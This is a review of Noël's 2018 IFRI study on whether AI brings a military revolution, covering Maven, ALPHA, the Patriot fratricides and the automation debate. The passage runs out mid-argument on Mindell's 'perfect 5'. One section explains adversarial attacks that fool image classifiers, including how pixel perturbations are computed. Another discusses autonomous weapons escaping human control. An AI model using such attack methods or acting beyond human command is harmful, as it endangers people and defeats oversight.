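# Jean-Christophe Noël's 2018 IFRI study on whether artificial intelligence brings a military revolution

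## The study, its author and its terms

In October 2018 the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), a think tank in Paris, published Jean-Christophe Noël's *Intelligence artificielle*, a French-language study of about 80 pages on whether artificial intelligence (AI) would bring a new military revolution. Noël (2018) concluded that the AI of the time would probably amplify the strategic choices armies had already made rather than revolutionise war. He conjectured that only a far more capable AI, able to match people at everything they do, might change the nature of war itself.

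Jean-Christophe Noël was a fighter pilot in the French air force before moving to staff posts, where he worked on doctrine and long-range forecasting. From 2006 to 2009 he was deputy head of cabinet to the air force's chief of staff, and he spent part of 2009 as a military fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. From 2012 to 2017 he covered politico-military affairs at the Foreign Ministry's policy planning centre. According to IFRI's *Jean-Christophe Noël*, the institute's page on him, he retired as a colonel in 2017 and is now an associate research fellow in its Security Studies Center. Many of the study's examples come from air combat and air defence, reflecting his background. Noël is not a computer scientist, and for the technical chapter he relies on histories and explanatory works by others.

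Thierry de Montbrial founded IFRI in 1979. It has about thirty permanent research fellows and, by its own account, gets 83% of its operating revenue from private sources. Noël's study is a general survey, number 84 in the Security Studies Center's Focus stratégique series, which also includes specialised papers. A notice at the front makes the author alone responsible for the opinions, so the study should not be read as French doctrine, or even as IFRI's position.

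### Why the question was live in 2018

Several governments had recently declared AI a military priority. The American effort had the longest history. In Pentagon usage, an "offset strategy" is an attempt to make up for a military disadvantage, usually with technology. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration faced larger Soviet conventional forces in Europe and did not want to raise military spending, so it relied on tactical nuclear weapons. After the Vietnam War, American planners turned to computers, information networks and precision munitions. This approach seemed to work in 1991, when a US-led coalition quickly crushed the Iraqi army.

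Russia and China then adopted much of the same technology and became able to obstruct American forces on their way to a crisis or a war. In the mid-2010s, the Pentagon responded with the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to restore the American lead over both countries through AI and autonomy. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who championed the plan, called advances in those two fields its "technological sauce". Noël explains that the plan aimed to make American superiority in conventional war so large that no other power would risk a fight.

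China's State Council published its own plan in July 2017, calling AI a new focal point of international competition and setting the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation. In the study, Noël gives the 2030s as the target date; in his article *L'Intelligence artificielle révolutionnera-t-elle l'art de la guerre ?* (2018), published two months later, he gives 2030. In September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be master of the world.

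France acted at about the same time, on a smaller scale. On 16 March 2018 Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, announced a plan for AI in the armed forces, with investment rising to 100 million euros a year and about fifty more specialists in data science and AI. She was speaking at the launch of Man Machine Teaming, a study by the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation of what AI could do for combat aircraft. The same month the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report on national AI strategy to the prime minister, and named defence as one of four sectors in which France and Europe should invest. In September France set up a Defence Innovation Agency.

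Public discussion, meanwhile, focused on catastrophe. Noël opens with the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI would redesign itself faster and faster and overtake humanity, and with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's picture of a world in which machines have made most people useless. He is wary of both. Following the French philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, he suspects that some companies and media figures favour such stories because they crowd out debate about products already on sale. He wants a more sober look at the short and medium term, but he goes beyond it in the last chapter, which concerns strong AI, and in the conclusion, which discusses cyborgs.

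### Weak AI and strong AI

Noël draws on three definitions of AI to reach his own. Yann LeCun, who then directed research at Facebook, described AI as getting machines to do things that people usually attribute to animals and humans. Noël likes this definition's brevity but thinks it makes people and machines look interchangeable. Villani treats AI as a quest to understand and reproduce human cognition, which Noël takes as a reminder to distinguish what exists from what may exist one day. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran a laboratory at Duke University, more modestly defines AI as a computer system's capacity to do tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or making a decision.

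Noël himself defines AI as a set of techniques for arranging matter so that it handles cognitive tasks effectively, by methods that need not derive from human experience. The last condition matters because it allows for a machine that reaches a good answer in a way no person would have. Noël returns to this possibility when he asks what would happen if machines drew up strategy.

He then divides the field by breadth. Weak AI performs specific, limited tasks. Strong AI, which did not exist in 2018, would match human cognitive performance across all the functions that people carry out, and a superintelligence would surpass it. "Weak" is a slightly misleading label, because a weak AI can be far better than any human at its one job. Noël's civilian examples make this plain:

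- In a test that researchers announced in May 2018, software identified 95% of melanomas in a set of medical photographs; doctors identified 87%.
- AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played 4.9 million games against itself and then crushed AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016.
- Libratus beat excellent poker players over 20 days and 120,000 hands, although it could not see their cards.

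None of these systems could do the others' work.

Many of the systems Noël has in mind learn from examples. In image recognition, operators give the software millions of pictures and tell it which ones show a certain object. The software turns each picture into a series of numbers, multiplies them by weights, and assigns the picture to the class if the result passes a threshold. When it gets a picture wrong, it adjusts the weights and tries again, until it can sort new pictures. Deep learning stacks many layers of these simple calculations. The first layers process pixels, and later ones process shapes or the features of a face. The method is inductive, extending past regularities to new cases, so the quality of the result depends heavily on the data. This is awkward for an army, because an enemy has every reason to behave in new ways.

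The line between weak and strong AI is less firm than it looks, because Noël uses two criteria. The body of the study separates them by breadth of ability, but the abstract also describes strong AI as entirely autonomous. Noël (2018), in the short editorial *Comment l'intelligence artificielle va transformer la guerre*, defines it as AI that can understand complex problems and solve them without any help. A system can have breadth or autonomy without the other. An air defence system may fire without a human order but be useful for nothing else, while a very versatile program may do nothing until somebody asks.

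Noël also uses a middle category that he does not name. When he discusses the strategies that AI would favour, he assumes weak AIs that are more capable than those of 2018 and work in a connected network, so his verdict on weak AI rests partly on machines that nobody had yet built.

### Decision cycles and revolutions

Much of Noël's argument concerns speed, which he analyses using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of the decision cycle by the American airman John Boyd. In Boyd's original case, a fighter pilot watches how the enemy aircraft moves, turns toward the best available position, decides and fires. Boyd later applied the cycle to any organisation with a task to carry out. A side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has finished responding to the last move, so, at least in theory, it controls the tempo of the fighting. It can space out its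 attacks or launch them all at once, and it can hit a valuable target moments after finding it.

Noël expects AI to speed up the observing and orienting steps of the loop first, since they largely involve collecting and interpreting information. He covers these steps in his chapter on the art of war. In the next chapter, he considers whether machines should also decide and act.

The October study never defines "military revolution", although the term is in its title. Near the end, Noël refers to the literature on military revolutions and in a footnote cites a 1994 article by the American strategist Andrew Krepinevich. He had already cited the same article on a different concept, the revolution in military affairs, so a reader who has only the October study could easily confuse the two. Noël gives definitions in his December article, where he distinguishes three degrees of change.

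A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in tactics set off by a new technology and followed by new concepts, organisations and equipment. The standard case is the American model of the 1990s, which combines data from sensors spread across the battlefield to give the commander an immediate view of the enemy's forces. He can then outmanoeuvre them or destroy them with guided weapons.

A military revolution is a deeper upheaval that changes how armies are built and how they fight, as well as politics and society. Historians first used the term for early modern Europe. In the seventeenth century, artillery and a renewed infantry led to specialised institutions for making cannon and supplying soldiers in the field. Only states could bear the cost, and they grew stronger as a result.

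Noël uses his third term, "mutation", to mean a change of civilisation in the relation between humans and war. Such changes are very rare. The futurologist Alvin Toffler counted three in human history (the agricultural, industrial and information revolutions). Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy at King's College London, counts two. He places the first about a hundred thousand years ago, when a shift in human cognition laid the foundations of war as people have known it since, and he expects AI to bring the second.

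The October study relies on an older distinction between the forms of war and its nature. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, defined war as an act of violence meant to force an opponent to submit to our will. Noël observes that new technologies have often changed how armies fight, but that none has ever cast doubt on that definition. His title raises the question of a military revolution, but he ends his last chapter on whether strong AI could alter war's nature. By the December definitions, a military revolution can happen without a change in war's nature, as it did in the seventeenth century, when cannon transformed the European state but war remained a violent contest of wills.

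### How Noël built the study

The study has four parts. Noël begins with the history of AI, how it works and its civilian uses at the time. The second part covers military uses, starting with the Pentagon's unhappy experience with computerised statistics in Vietnam, and presents AI as a continuation of the 1990s revolution in military affairs (RMA). The third contrasts enthusiasts for automation with "military humanism", Noël's label for a loose group of critics who want humans to keep command of war and its machines, and then looks for arrangements both camps could accept. The fourth covers China's bet on AI, the periods of disappointment in AI research, the cost of the technology, the influence of political culture and, finally, strong AI.

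Noël synthesises existing work and adds no new data or simulations. He does not estimate the cost of the changes he describes because, as he points out, nobody had a developed model for doing so. The 151 footnotes cite mainly published work, much of it American: defence news sites, think-tank papers, Pentagon speeches and histories of the Vietnam War. One note cites an interview with an unnamed military expert. Noël relies heavily on a single source for the Chinese army, a 2017 report by Elsa Kania for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

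These habits limit what the study can prove. It is a good guide to what Western defence circles were reading and worrying about in 2018, but weaker evidence on whether particular systems worked, because many of the descriptions come from the press or from the organisations behind the projects. Noël bases much of his argument on historical cases. Beyond them he is conjecturing, as he admits at the start of his conclusion, where he reminds readers that the developments he has described are hypothetical.

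The study also contains minor errors. Noël credits Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with "200 000 millions" of positions a second, or 200 billion. The usual figure is about 200 million. Hawking appears as "Hawkins" in the main text but is spelled correctly in the footnote. Neither error affects the argument, but the first is a reason to check the study's numbers before reusing them.

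Noël followed the study with two shorter texts. One, an editorial that IFRI published on 5 November 2018, summarises the study's argument in six pages. Its most useful addition is a comparison of three models of automation. In the first, the loyal wingman, a robot accompanies a crewed aircraft, vehicle or ship and acts only on its leader's intentions. In the second, flocking, one human directs a herd of specialised robots, delegates tasks to them and can step in. In the third, which Noël calls "Terminator", the AI plans and carries out the whole task.

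The article appeared on 4 December 2018 in *Politique étrangère*, IFRI's journal. It covers much of the same material in twelve pages, but Noël reorganised it around the three degrees of change, so his answer now depends on how far AI advances.

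## Military uses of AI and the case for continuity

Noël mainly argues that weak AI extends the revolution in military affairs (RMA) of the 1990s, which combined sensors, networks and guided weapons. He first addresses the Vietnam War, an awkward precedent because the United States had already tried to direct that war with computerised data and lost.

### The Vietnam precedent

Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, had made his name with statistical management at Ford. He put Alain Enthoven in charge of systems analysis at the Pentagon, and Enthoven hired young analysts, the "Whiz Kids", who used computers to support decisions. Noël retells a famous story about this approach. In 1969, staff fed a computer everything they knew about Vietnam and the United States, including population, national product and the size of the armies. An analyst asked when America would win,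 and the computer answered that America had won in 1964.

The body count was the most damaging measure. Some soldiers took needless risks to count enemy dead, and a few died doing it. Units reported false figures to please their superiors. Analysts could not connect the totals to the course of the war. Signs that meant more to the men on patrol, such as villagers' smiles, never entered the database.

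Noël blames the failure on the users rather than the method. The Americans collected too many indicators, chose them badly and could not process what they had, while officers rotated home too soon to challenge the routine. He draws on Enthoven, who himself criticised the body count but thought the Pentagon had done too little analysis. Even rough data could have shown how each side was faring if someone had interpreted them. Noël concludes that the failure is no reason to rule out AI in advance.

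That conclusion is modest enough to accept. But Enthoven was defending his own office, and poor interpretation was only part of the problem. The reports were false before any analyst saw them, and software trained on them would have learned the same falsehoods. As long as an army rewards high numbers, its units will keep reporting them, whatever tools it uses to tally them.

### What the Pentagon and others were building

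In April 2018 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the department had 592 projects with some form of AI. Noël picks out a few and sorts them into five functions.

Noël starts with uses of AI for managing and simulating the environment, which mostly help command and training. Soldiers abroad could use civilian translation software. A program like the traffic app Waze could find the quickest route across an unfamiliar megacity and avoid streets where roadside bombs are likely. SWORD, a wargame from the company MASA, controls the enemy in a simulated land battle. Its units follow their doctrine, so a staff can rehearse against the expected enemy but not an inventive one.

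The largest group of military uses is detecting and processing data. Software can identify a submarine by its sound or search tens of thousands of documents for names and acronyms. It can compare an engine's temperatures and pressures with earlier readings so that mechanics can replace a part before it fails. In cyber defence, it learns from log files what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, including new kinds of attack. It can track a car to learn its owner's habits, or find a wanted person's face in a crowd. Noël adds that authoritarian governments can use the same tool to record who attends a demonstration. Apart from maintenance, which belongs to logistics, nearly all of these uses are intelligence or security work.

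Noël uses "simplifying" to mean finding the useful part of a very large amount of data. He cites Johnson and Wald (2017), who put the US Air Force's drone video for 2011 at more than 325,000 hours, or about 37 years of continuous footage. An analyst working 1,800 hours a year would need about 180 years to watch it.

Robert Work launched Project Maven in April 2017 to detect and classify objects in such footage. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. By December, intelligence analysts in special operations were trying the software on video from small ScanEagle drones. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the team refined the algorithm six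 times in about eight days.

Noël, citing the same article, reports that Maven's software recognised the people, vehicles and buildings it was looking for in 80% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because he gives no rate of false alarms and no score for a human analyst on the same video. The task was also less harmless than the experts had advised, since he places Maven within the plan of strikes against Islamic State, where a wrong label could lead to a wrong target. Maven was still a small experiment in 2018, but Pigman (2026) reported in *AI at war* that by April 2026 it was at the centre of the American strikes on Iran.

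The study's example of automation is Consolidated Afloat Networks and Enterprise Services (CANES), a US Navy system for administering computer networks. The aircraft carrier USS Truman has 3,400 local networks in more than 2,700 places. AI is meant to monitor networks like these and produce patches when it detects a threat. CANES is also supposed to merge the sensor data of a whole naval group and suggest which ship should fire. This function and a face-recognition lock on a soldier's gun are the only items in the survey that directly concern the use of weapons.

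Prediction is the most ambitious function. The Pentagon's COMPASS programme aims to work out what an opponent intends in a "grey zone" conflict, below the level of conventional war. It combines game theory, modelling and simulation, and draws on video, text and images that the Pentagon already collects. Noël compares it to poker software, which allows for as many possibilities as it can and limits the risk, without trying to read the opponent's mind. He reports no results from the programme.

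Most of the uses Noël surveys are in intelligence, with some in logistics and command support. This fits the revolution in military affairs (RMA), which also depended on information. The survey is incomplete, though, because Noël leaves automated weapons for his next chapter.

Noël ends the survey by agreeing with the American political scientist Michael Horowitz that AI is an enabler rather than a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz likens it to electricity or the combustion engine. Noël infers that no single AI machine will dominate the battlefield, and that research should focus on how AI improves the work armies already do.

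The comparison supports the case for continuity less than it seems to, because an enabler can still revolutionise war. The engine was an enabler too, and Noël himself points out in his last chapter that it removed the horse from armies within a few decades, after three thousand years of use.

### From the RMA to the Third Offset

The direct argument for continuity comes from American doctrine. With the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon repeated the approach that had produced the RMA, looking for a technology that would solve its tactical problems and betting on fielding it quickly. In the 1990s Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, hoped that well-placed sensors would give American operators perfect knowledge of an area measuring 350 by 350 kilometres. Noël expects AI to widen that ambition, with data covering the enemy's economy, doctrine, psychology and commanders'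 reasoning, and software comparing the current picture with older ones to show how the situation is developing.

Noël sums up the tactical change in three slogans. The slogan for Vietnam was "Search and Destroy", because finding the enemy took a large, separate effort. The revolution in military affairs (RMA) brought "See it, Shoot it", because forces could fire as soon as they detected a target. For AI he proposes "Find it, Manage it", because he expects commanders to know enough about an opponent to choose among responses ranging from surveillance to destruction.

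All this is good evidence of what American planners intended but weaker evidence of what will happen, because trying to extend an old advantage may bring changes they did not plan.

### Speed, attack and terrain

The first strategy that Noël says better, connected weak AIs would favour relies on speed. If one side's software completes the first steps of the OODA loop faster than any staff could, the enemy may only be able to react, resulting in a new kind of blitzkrieg. The gain in speed has since become real, with GZERO Media (2026) reporting that language models had raised the number of targets Maven could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000.

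Noël has no doubt that AI will favour the attacker, a conclusion he draws from its speed. Defenders traditionally play for time, hide, disperse, dig in and manoeuvre, and he expects AI to make all of these less effective. He thinks it could invalidate Clausewitz's maxim that defence is the stronger form of war.

Noël's claim that AI favours the attacker is open to doubt, because faster observation also helps a defender, who sees the attack forming sooner. His last chapter supplies a counterexample, in which automated systems fight each other under the command of distant AIs. Signals take time to travel, so a force operating far from home could react more slowly than a well-equipped defender. Noël cites Kenneth Payne for the claim but offers no battle or simulation to support it.

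Noël is more convincing on terrain, where he expects AI to bring its first gains at sea and in the air, and also in space and cyberspace. Algorithms do well when there are few objects, which obey fixed rules and interact little. Aircraft and warships are few, gravity and drag constrain them, and analysts know the range of their missiles and the performance of their engines. On land, there are many more interactions because of the soldiers and civilians present. Victory in the other domains would open the way to operations on land, the sequence Western forces have preferred since 1945.

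### The ALPHA simulation

The study's main example from air combat is ALPHA, a program that the company Psibernetix developed with the University of Cincinnati and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, fought it in a simulator. He never scored a kill and ALPHA shot him down every time, although he could easily beat the laboratory's previous program. Reilly (2016), in *Beyond video games*, reported that ALPHA went on to beat other experts, even when its aircraft had handicaps in speed, turning, missiles and sensors.

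ALPHA consists of many small sets of if-then rules. Each set turns measurements into verbal categories, such as "far away" or "very threatening", and then applies rules to them. For example, the program fires if the launch computer's confidence is moderate and the likely accuracy is very high. Separate branches handle firing, evasion and high-level tactics, which keeps the number of rules manageable. The developers generated random versions of the program, had them fight each other, and combined the winners' rules over many generations. They also added tactics from human experts.

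The details of the test weaken it considerably. Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, describe a mission beyond visual range in which ALPHA flies four aircraft against two. The two have longer-range missiles and a radar plane to guide them, and ALPHA has more aircraft partly to compensate. One of its best tactics depends on having more aircraft. An aircraft on one flank fires a missile that is unlikely to hit, the target turns away to dodge it, and an aircraft on the other flank fires once the target has lost its best escape route.

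Lee also co-wrote the paper and helped devise the tactics that beat him. Noël calls him a seasoned former fighter pilot, but Ernest and Cohen describe him as a former air battle manager (an officer who directs aircraft in combat) who had also flown in several fighters. They call the tests against humans preliminary and leave formal results to later publications.

Noël also writes that ALPHA could examine its options and respond 250 times faster than its human opponents. Reilly's article instead compares ALPHA's speed with the time a human takes to blink. Ernest and Cohen give 6.5 milliseconds for a full cycle, from reading the sensors to changing the plan, and 150 to 300 milliseconds for a human's visual reaction. By those figures, ALPHA was 23 to 46 times as fast as a human's visual reaction. People need longer to plan than to react, so ALPHA's advantage is large, but nobody measured the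 factor of 250 against human decisions.

ALPHA was narrow, too. Its creator, Nick Ernest, told the radio station WVXU that it was "a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem". *Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization* (2017) says that the method makes decisions people can interpret, but has the drawback that developers must design the whole system from the top down.

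Noël grants that ALPHA's superiority remains to be proved outside a simulator. In the later AlphaDogfight Trial, also held in simulation, an AI flying an F-16 beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, 2021). This trial met one of the objections, because the pilot was not on the team behind the winning AI.

Noël expects AI to improve training by providing simulated enemies that learn how a pilot or a planning staff reacts and then try something different. ALPHA supports this forecast more firmly than it supports more dramatic ones, because its main purpose in 2015 was to give pilots an opponent to train against, and it did that well.

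### Individuals as targets

On land, Noël thinks AI would threaten both large formations and individuals. Large units follow set procedures, which a capable AI could learn to read. He compares this to the strategist Jomini, who knew Napoleon personally and suggested to the allies the plan that defeated him in 1814. Large units also need heavy supply lines, and software could identify the points where a strike would paralyse them.

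Noël takes the term "hyper-personalisation of war" from the American general Charles Dunlap, who used it in 2014 to describe using big data as a weapon against particular people. An army could send soldiers messages based on their online profiles, tempting them to reveal their position, surrender or desert. It could feed false news to influential people on the other side. In counter-insurgency, biometric records would help identify inhabitants who had taken part in attacks. Intelligence services could also study promising officers and politicians for years to learn how they make decisions and handle stress, in case they are in charge during a future war.

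His main evidence is the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which personal data from 87 million Facebook users was used to target election propaganda. The affair shows that such data can be obtained and used. Noël does not show that the messages changed anyone's vote, and persuading a soldier to desert is surely harder. The idea also fits poorly with the case for continuity, because the RMA was about finding and destroying forces, whereas using personal data this way is closer to advertising and police work.

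### What could blunt the advantage

Noël raises many of the objections himself. Russian analysts of the Third Offset Strategy know that their country cannot match American spending, so they still prefer to answer direct aggression by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can do so much damage that they cancel any conventional advantage, including one from AI.

Weaker opponents can turn to irregular war. Insurgents will probably adopt AI through ordinary commercial apps. The societies they fight in are very hard to model. Noël reproduces a diagram that General Stanley McChrystal's staff used in 2009 to depict the Afghan insurgency, which was densely packed with causes and effects but still simplified the situation. Speed may be the wrong goal in such a war, because societies change far more slowly than computers calculate.

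An opponent can use a hybrid strategy to make the modelling harder, mixing regular troops with militias and mercenaries, using equipment that has both civilian and military purposes, and extending the fight to the media, the economy and diplomacy. Predictions get worse with each added actor that has its own motives.

Other states compete directly, using air defence and anti-ship missiles to keep Western forces out of a region. Noël thinks this is the strategy AI would counter most easily, because software can analyse how such systems perform and help design attacks on them. This fits his argument about terrain, and it implies that AI would be most useful against the problem the Third Offset was designed to solve and least useful in the kind of war the United States had been fighting since 2001.

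Progress in AI might stop. Research had already gone through two "winters", when interest and money dried up. In the 1970s computers were too weak for what researchers had promised. In the late 1980s "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, were tedious to design and too cumbersome to update. The first neural network dates from 1957, and the approach took half a century to pay off. The possibility of another winter was sensible to raise in 2018, but a third has not come.

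A more lasting problem is the cost of data storage, secure networks and constant software updates. On a fixed budget, an army would have to give up other equipment or supply AI to only some levels of command. Noël cites Stephen Biddle, an American scholar who argued during the debates on the RMA that well-trained troops with somewhat older equipment are preferable to badly trained troops with the latest. Biddle holds that the tactical problems of land war have stayed the same since the early twentieth century. Attackers need cover, concealment, dispersion, small units that manoeuvre independently, suppressive fire and cooperation between arms. Defenders need depth, reserves and well-judged counter-attacks.

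Biddle's argument conflicts with what Noël wrote earlier about attack. If AI can find troops who hide and disperse, it undermines the skills Biddle values, but otherwise much of the attacker's new advantage disappears. Both views could hold if AI removes concealment at sea and in the air but not on land, which the argument about terrain would allow, though Noël does not work this out.

### Does the evidence support the verdict?

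Noël concludes that weak AI will probably amplify existing strategy rather than revolutionise war. This is convincing for the systems he surveys, most of which help people do existing work faster and with more data. His November editorial adds another reason to expect amplification. People choose the data from which machines learn, and their biases shape that choice, so Noël warns that the software may confirm what its trainers already prefer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still found mostly narrow applications in the US military, which had made the strikes on Iran faster and larger without changing how America fights.

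The case for continuity is less secure for the better, connected AIs Noël goes on to imagine. If attack became stronger than defence and large land formations became too easy to read and cut off from supplies, armies would have to organise themselves differently. If states also profiled and manipulated individuals on a large scale, the change would reach politics and society. By the definition in Noël's December article, weak AI would then have caused a military revolution. His objections about enemies, budgets and training explain why the change might not go so far, but an army with enough money and the right opponent could escape several of them. He never says how capable weak AI would have to become to cause a revolution rather than just amplification.

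## How far decisions could pass from soldiers to machines

The uses of AI described so far mostly help people observe and interpret. Noël's third chapter covers the other half of the OODA loop, deciding and acting. He contrasts the case for full automation with "military humanism" and then looks for a compromise.

### The case for full automation

Human thought has always limited the pace of war, because officers need time to analyse a situation and choose a response, and their subordinates have to understand an order before they can carry it out. Computers that followed and interpreted the battle and sent instructions straight to automated weapons would remove most of this delay. They would also be unaffected by fatigue, stress and lapses of attention.

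Navies accepted part of this argument decades ago. The US Navy introduced Aegis in the 1980s to defend its fleet against aircraft and missiles. Noël lists its four modes, in which people do less and less:

- In semi-automatic mode, people decide when to fire and at what, with the system's help.
- In "automatic special" mode, people set the priorities (missiles first, then bombers, then fighters, for example) and the system acts on them.
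- In automatic mode, the system works alone and keeps people informed.
- In "casualty" mode, the system chooses whatever tasks seem most likely to save the ship.

Hypersonic missiles leave even less time to react, which strengthens the case for automated systems like Aegis. But Aegis is a limited precedent because its task is narrow and defensive, and officers can choose its mode before an attack.

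Enthusiasts want to go much further. The American general John Allen uses the word "hyperwar" for a conflict in which humans make almost no decisions and responses are nearly instantaneous. Wang Weixing, a research director in the Chinese army, writes of war at the speed of light. In such a war, a central AI could direct many robots, using some to feint, some to exhaust the defenders and others to make the final attack. Because the robots would carry no crew, designers could give up heavy armour for speed and agility.

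Swarms would need no central direction, because each small robot follows simple rules and reacts to its neighbours, which makes the group behave coherently. A defender facing hundreds of armed robots has to destroy nearly all of them, while the attacker can accept heavy losses. Cheap machines could therefore threaten the few, very expensive weapons on which Western armies rely, although small robots have short ranges and carry little.

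The argument is hard to dismiss because an army that prefers to keep people in charge will be at a disadvantage if its enemy does not share that preference. Noël grants in his November editorial that a human presence could become useless or even counterproductive when weapons are too fast and situations too complex. Still, Allen and Wang offer forecasts, and the tests that Noël cites did not take place in combat. ALPHA beat its human opponents in a simulator. At the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, software found flaws in opponents' programs while protecting its own.

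### What the military humanists fear

The people Noël calls military humanists have no manifesto and differ in their motives, but they agree that war is too serious to leave to algorithms. Several of their objections concern reliability, including that of image recognition. A sticker on a stop sign can make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign, and slight changes to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon.

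Noël misreports the panda experiment when he writes that the software identified the panda in 57.7% of cases. That figure is a confidence score for a single photograph. The network was 57.7% confident that the photograph showed a panda and, after the experimenters altered the image, 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon. Noël's source, Richbourg (2018), in *'It's Either a Panda or a Gibbon'*, gives the scores correctly but adds that the experimenters changed only 0.04% of the pixel values. In fact, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered the whole image by the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture (about 0.4% of the range).

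Goodfellow and colleagues calculated for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the network's error, then changed it slightly in that direction. Each change is too small to see, but an image has so many pixels that together they can greatly change the network's answer. An enemy would rarely have the access to the network that this calculation requires, but he might be able to use a substitute network, because the same altered images often fool other networks. He would also have to change what a camera sees, which is harder than editing a file, so the sticker is the more worrying example for an army. Training on altered images helps. In a test with handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, which is still high for a weapon.

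Enemies also adapt in simpler ways. By 2007 Iraqi insurgents had devised more than 90 methods of setting off roadside bombs. When the US Army sent robots to destroy them, the insurgents built small walls of cement or rubbish around the bombs and sometimes placed them high up. Software trained on the previous year's bombs would have struggled with these changes.

Another worry is that nobody can follow a neural network's reasoning as it happens. If it proposes an unusual plan and time is short, a commander has to trust the plan blindly or lose time doubting it. The problem would be worse in a coalition, where the leading country might impose a plan the algorithm recommended on its allies without being able to explain the reasoning behind it.

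### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People may also trust a machine too much. Noël's main evidence is the Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile, which destroyed two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. But after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust the automatic mode and cut back crews' training and experience.

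Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path met a Patriot missile battery's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic identification request but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without the airmen knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal, and some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

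Noël instead writes that the machine gave the order automatically and that no operator intervened. Breaking Defense, the news site whose account he follows, also reports that the batteries were in automatic mode. But the British inquiry found that the crew launched the missile, and American Forces Press Service (2004) reported a similar American finding, that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense". If the crew did decide to fire, the problem was over-trust and poor information rather than a loss of control over the machine, and giving people the final say did not save the Tornado.

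The Army then tried to give people more control. Batteries left their computers in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could check again before anything fired. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director (Noël places him in a battery) ordered the launchers to "ready". He wanted them prepared to fire, but the order reconnected them to a computer that had already decided to engage, and a missile launched at once. As it neared the supposed target, its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot was killed.

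In this case, a commander actually lost control because of a measure meant to give him more. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

### Objections that better software would not remove

Other objections depend less on how well the machines work. The humanists in Noël's study doubt that weak AI, which handles one limited task at a time, could understand the political setting that gives a battle its value. Napoleon, for example, won the battle of Borodino in 1812 but gained nothing politically, because Tsar Alexander fought on.

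Their ethical rule is that no autonomous machine should kill a human being, and that someone must always be answerable for a shot. Noël imagines an AI that has data on every soldier's physical condition and advises sending one unit on a diversion while another makes the main assault. If the officer followed this advice, an algorithm would have determined who faced which danger, but the officer would still be responsible because the machine only advises. The main danger is that officers would stop exercising their judgment, as some Patriot crews apparently did.

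The cultural objection is that soldiers build their identity on facing death, and robots in the front line would take that role from them. This explains why armies might resist automation, but it isn't a strong enough reason to reject machines that could spare soldiers' lives.

Military humanists accept machines as assistants. They prefer the loyal wingman, a robot that acts only on its leader's intentions. It could carry extra ammunition, watch part of the sky and learn to anticipate its leader's moves. It fits armies' existing chain of command, and Noël thinks they could field it soon. However, it would be slower than a robot that decides for itself, because it has to wait for a person's decision.

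### Noël's middle way

Noël argues that the two camps exaggerate their disagreement, because nothing is completely autonomous. Armies train soldiers to follow orders and procedures, and engineers build their own assumptions into robots. Western armies would quickly withdraw a robot that ignored civilian casualties.

Noël borrows a rule from David Mindell, a professor of aeronautics. On Mindell's scale, 0 is a system designed entirely for human control and 10 is a fully automatic one. The aerospace projects he studied were closest to 5, which he calls the "perfect 5". Apollo's computers could have landed on the Moon unaided, but engineers came under pressure to add controls that let the astronauts take over. On Mars, scientists kept the ability to direct the rovers from Earth despite delays of about twenty minutes. The rovers took four years to do what a geologist on Earth does in a week,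 and NASA accepted this because time was not decisive.

These cases are a poor guide to combat. No enemy was trying to exploit the delay on Mars, whereas advocates of hyperwar claim that time will be decisive. Apollo's design also reflected what astronauts and their supporters wanted, and it may not have been the best one.

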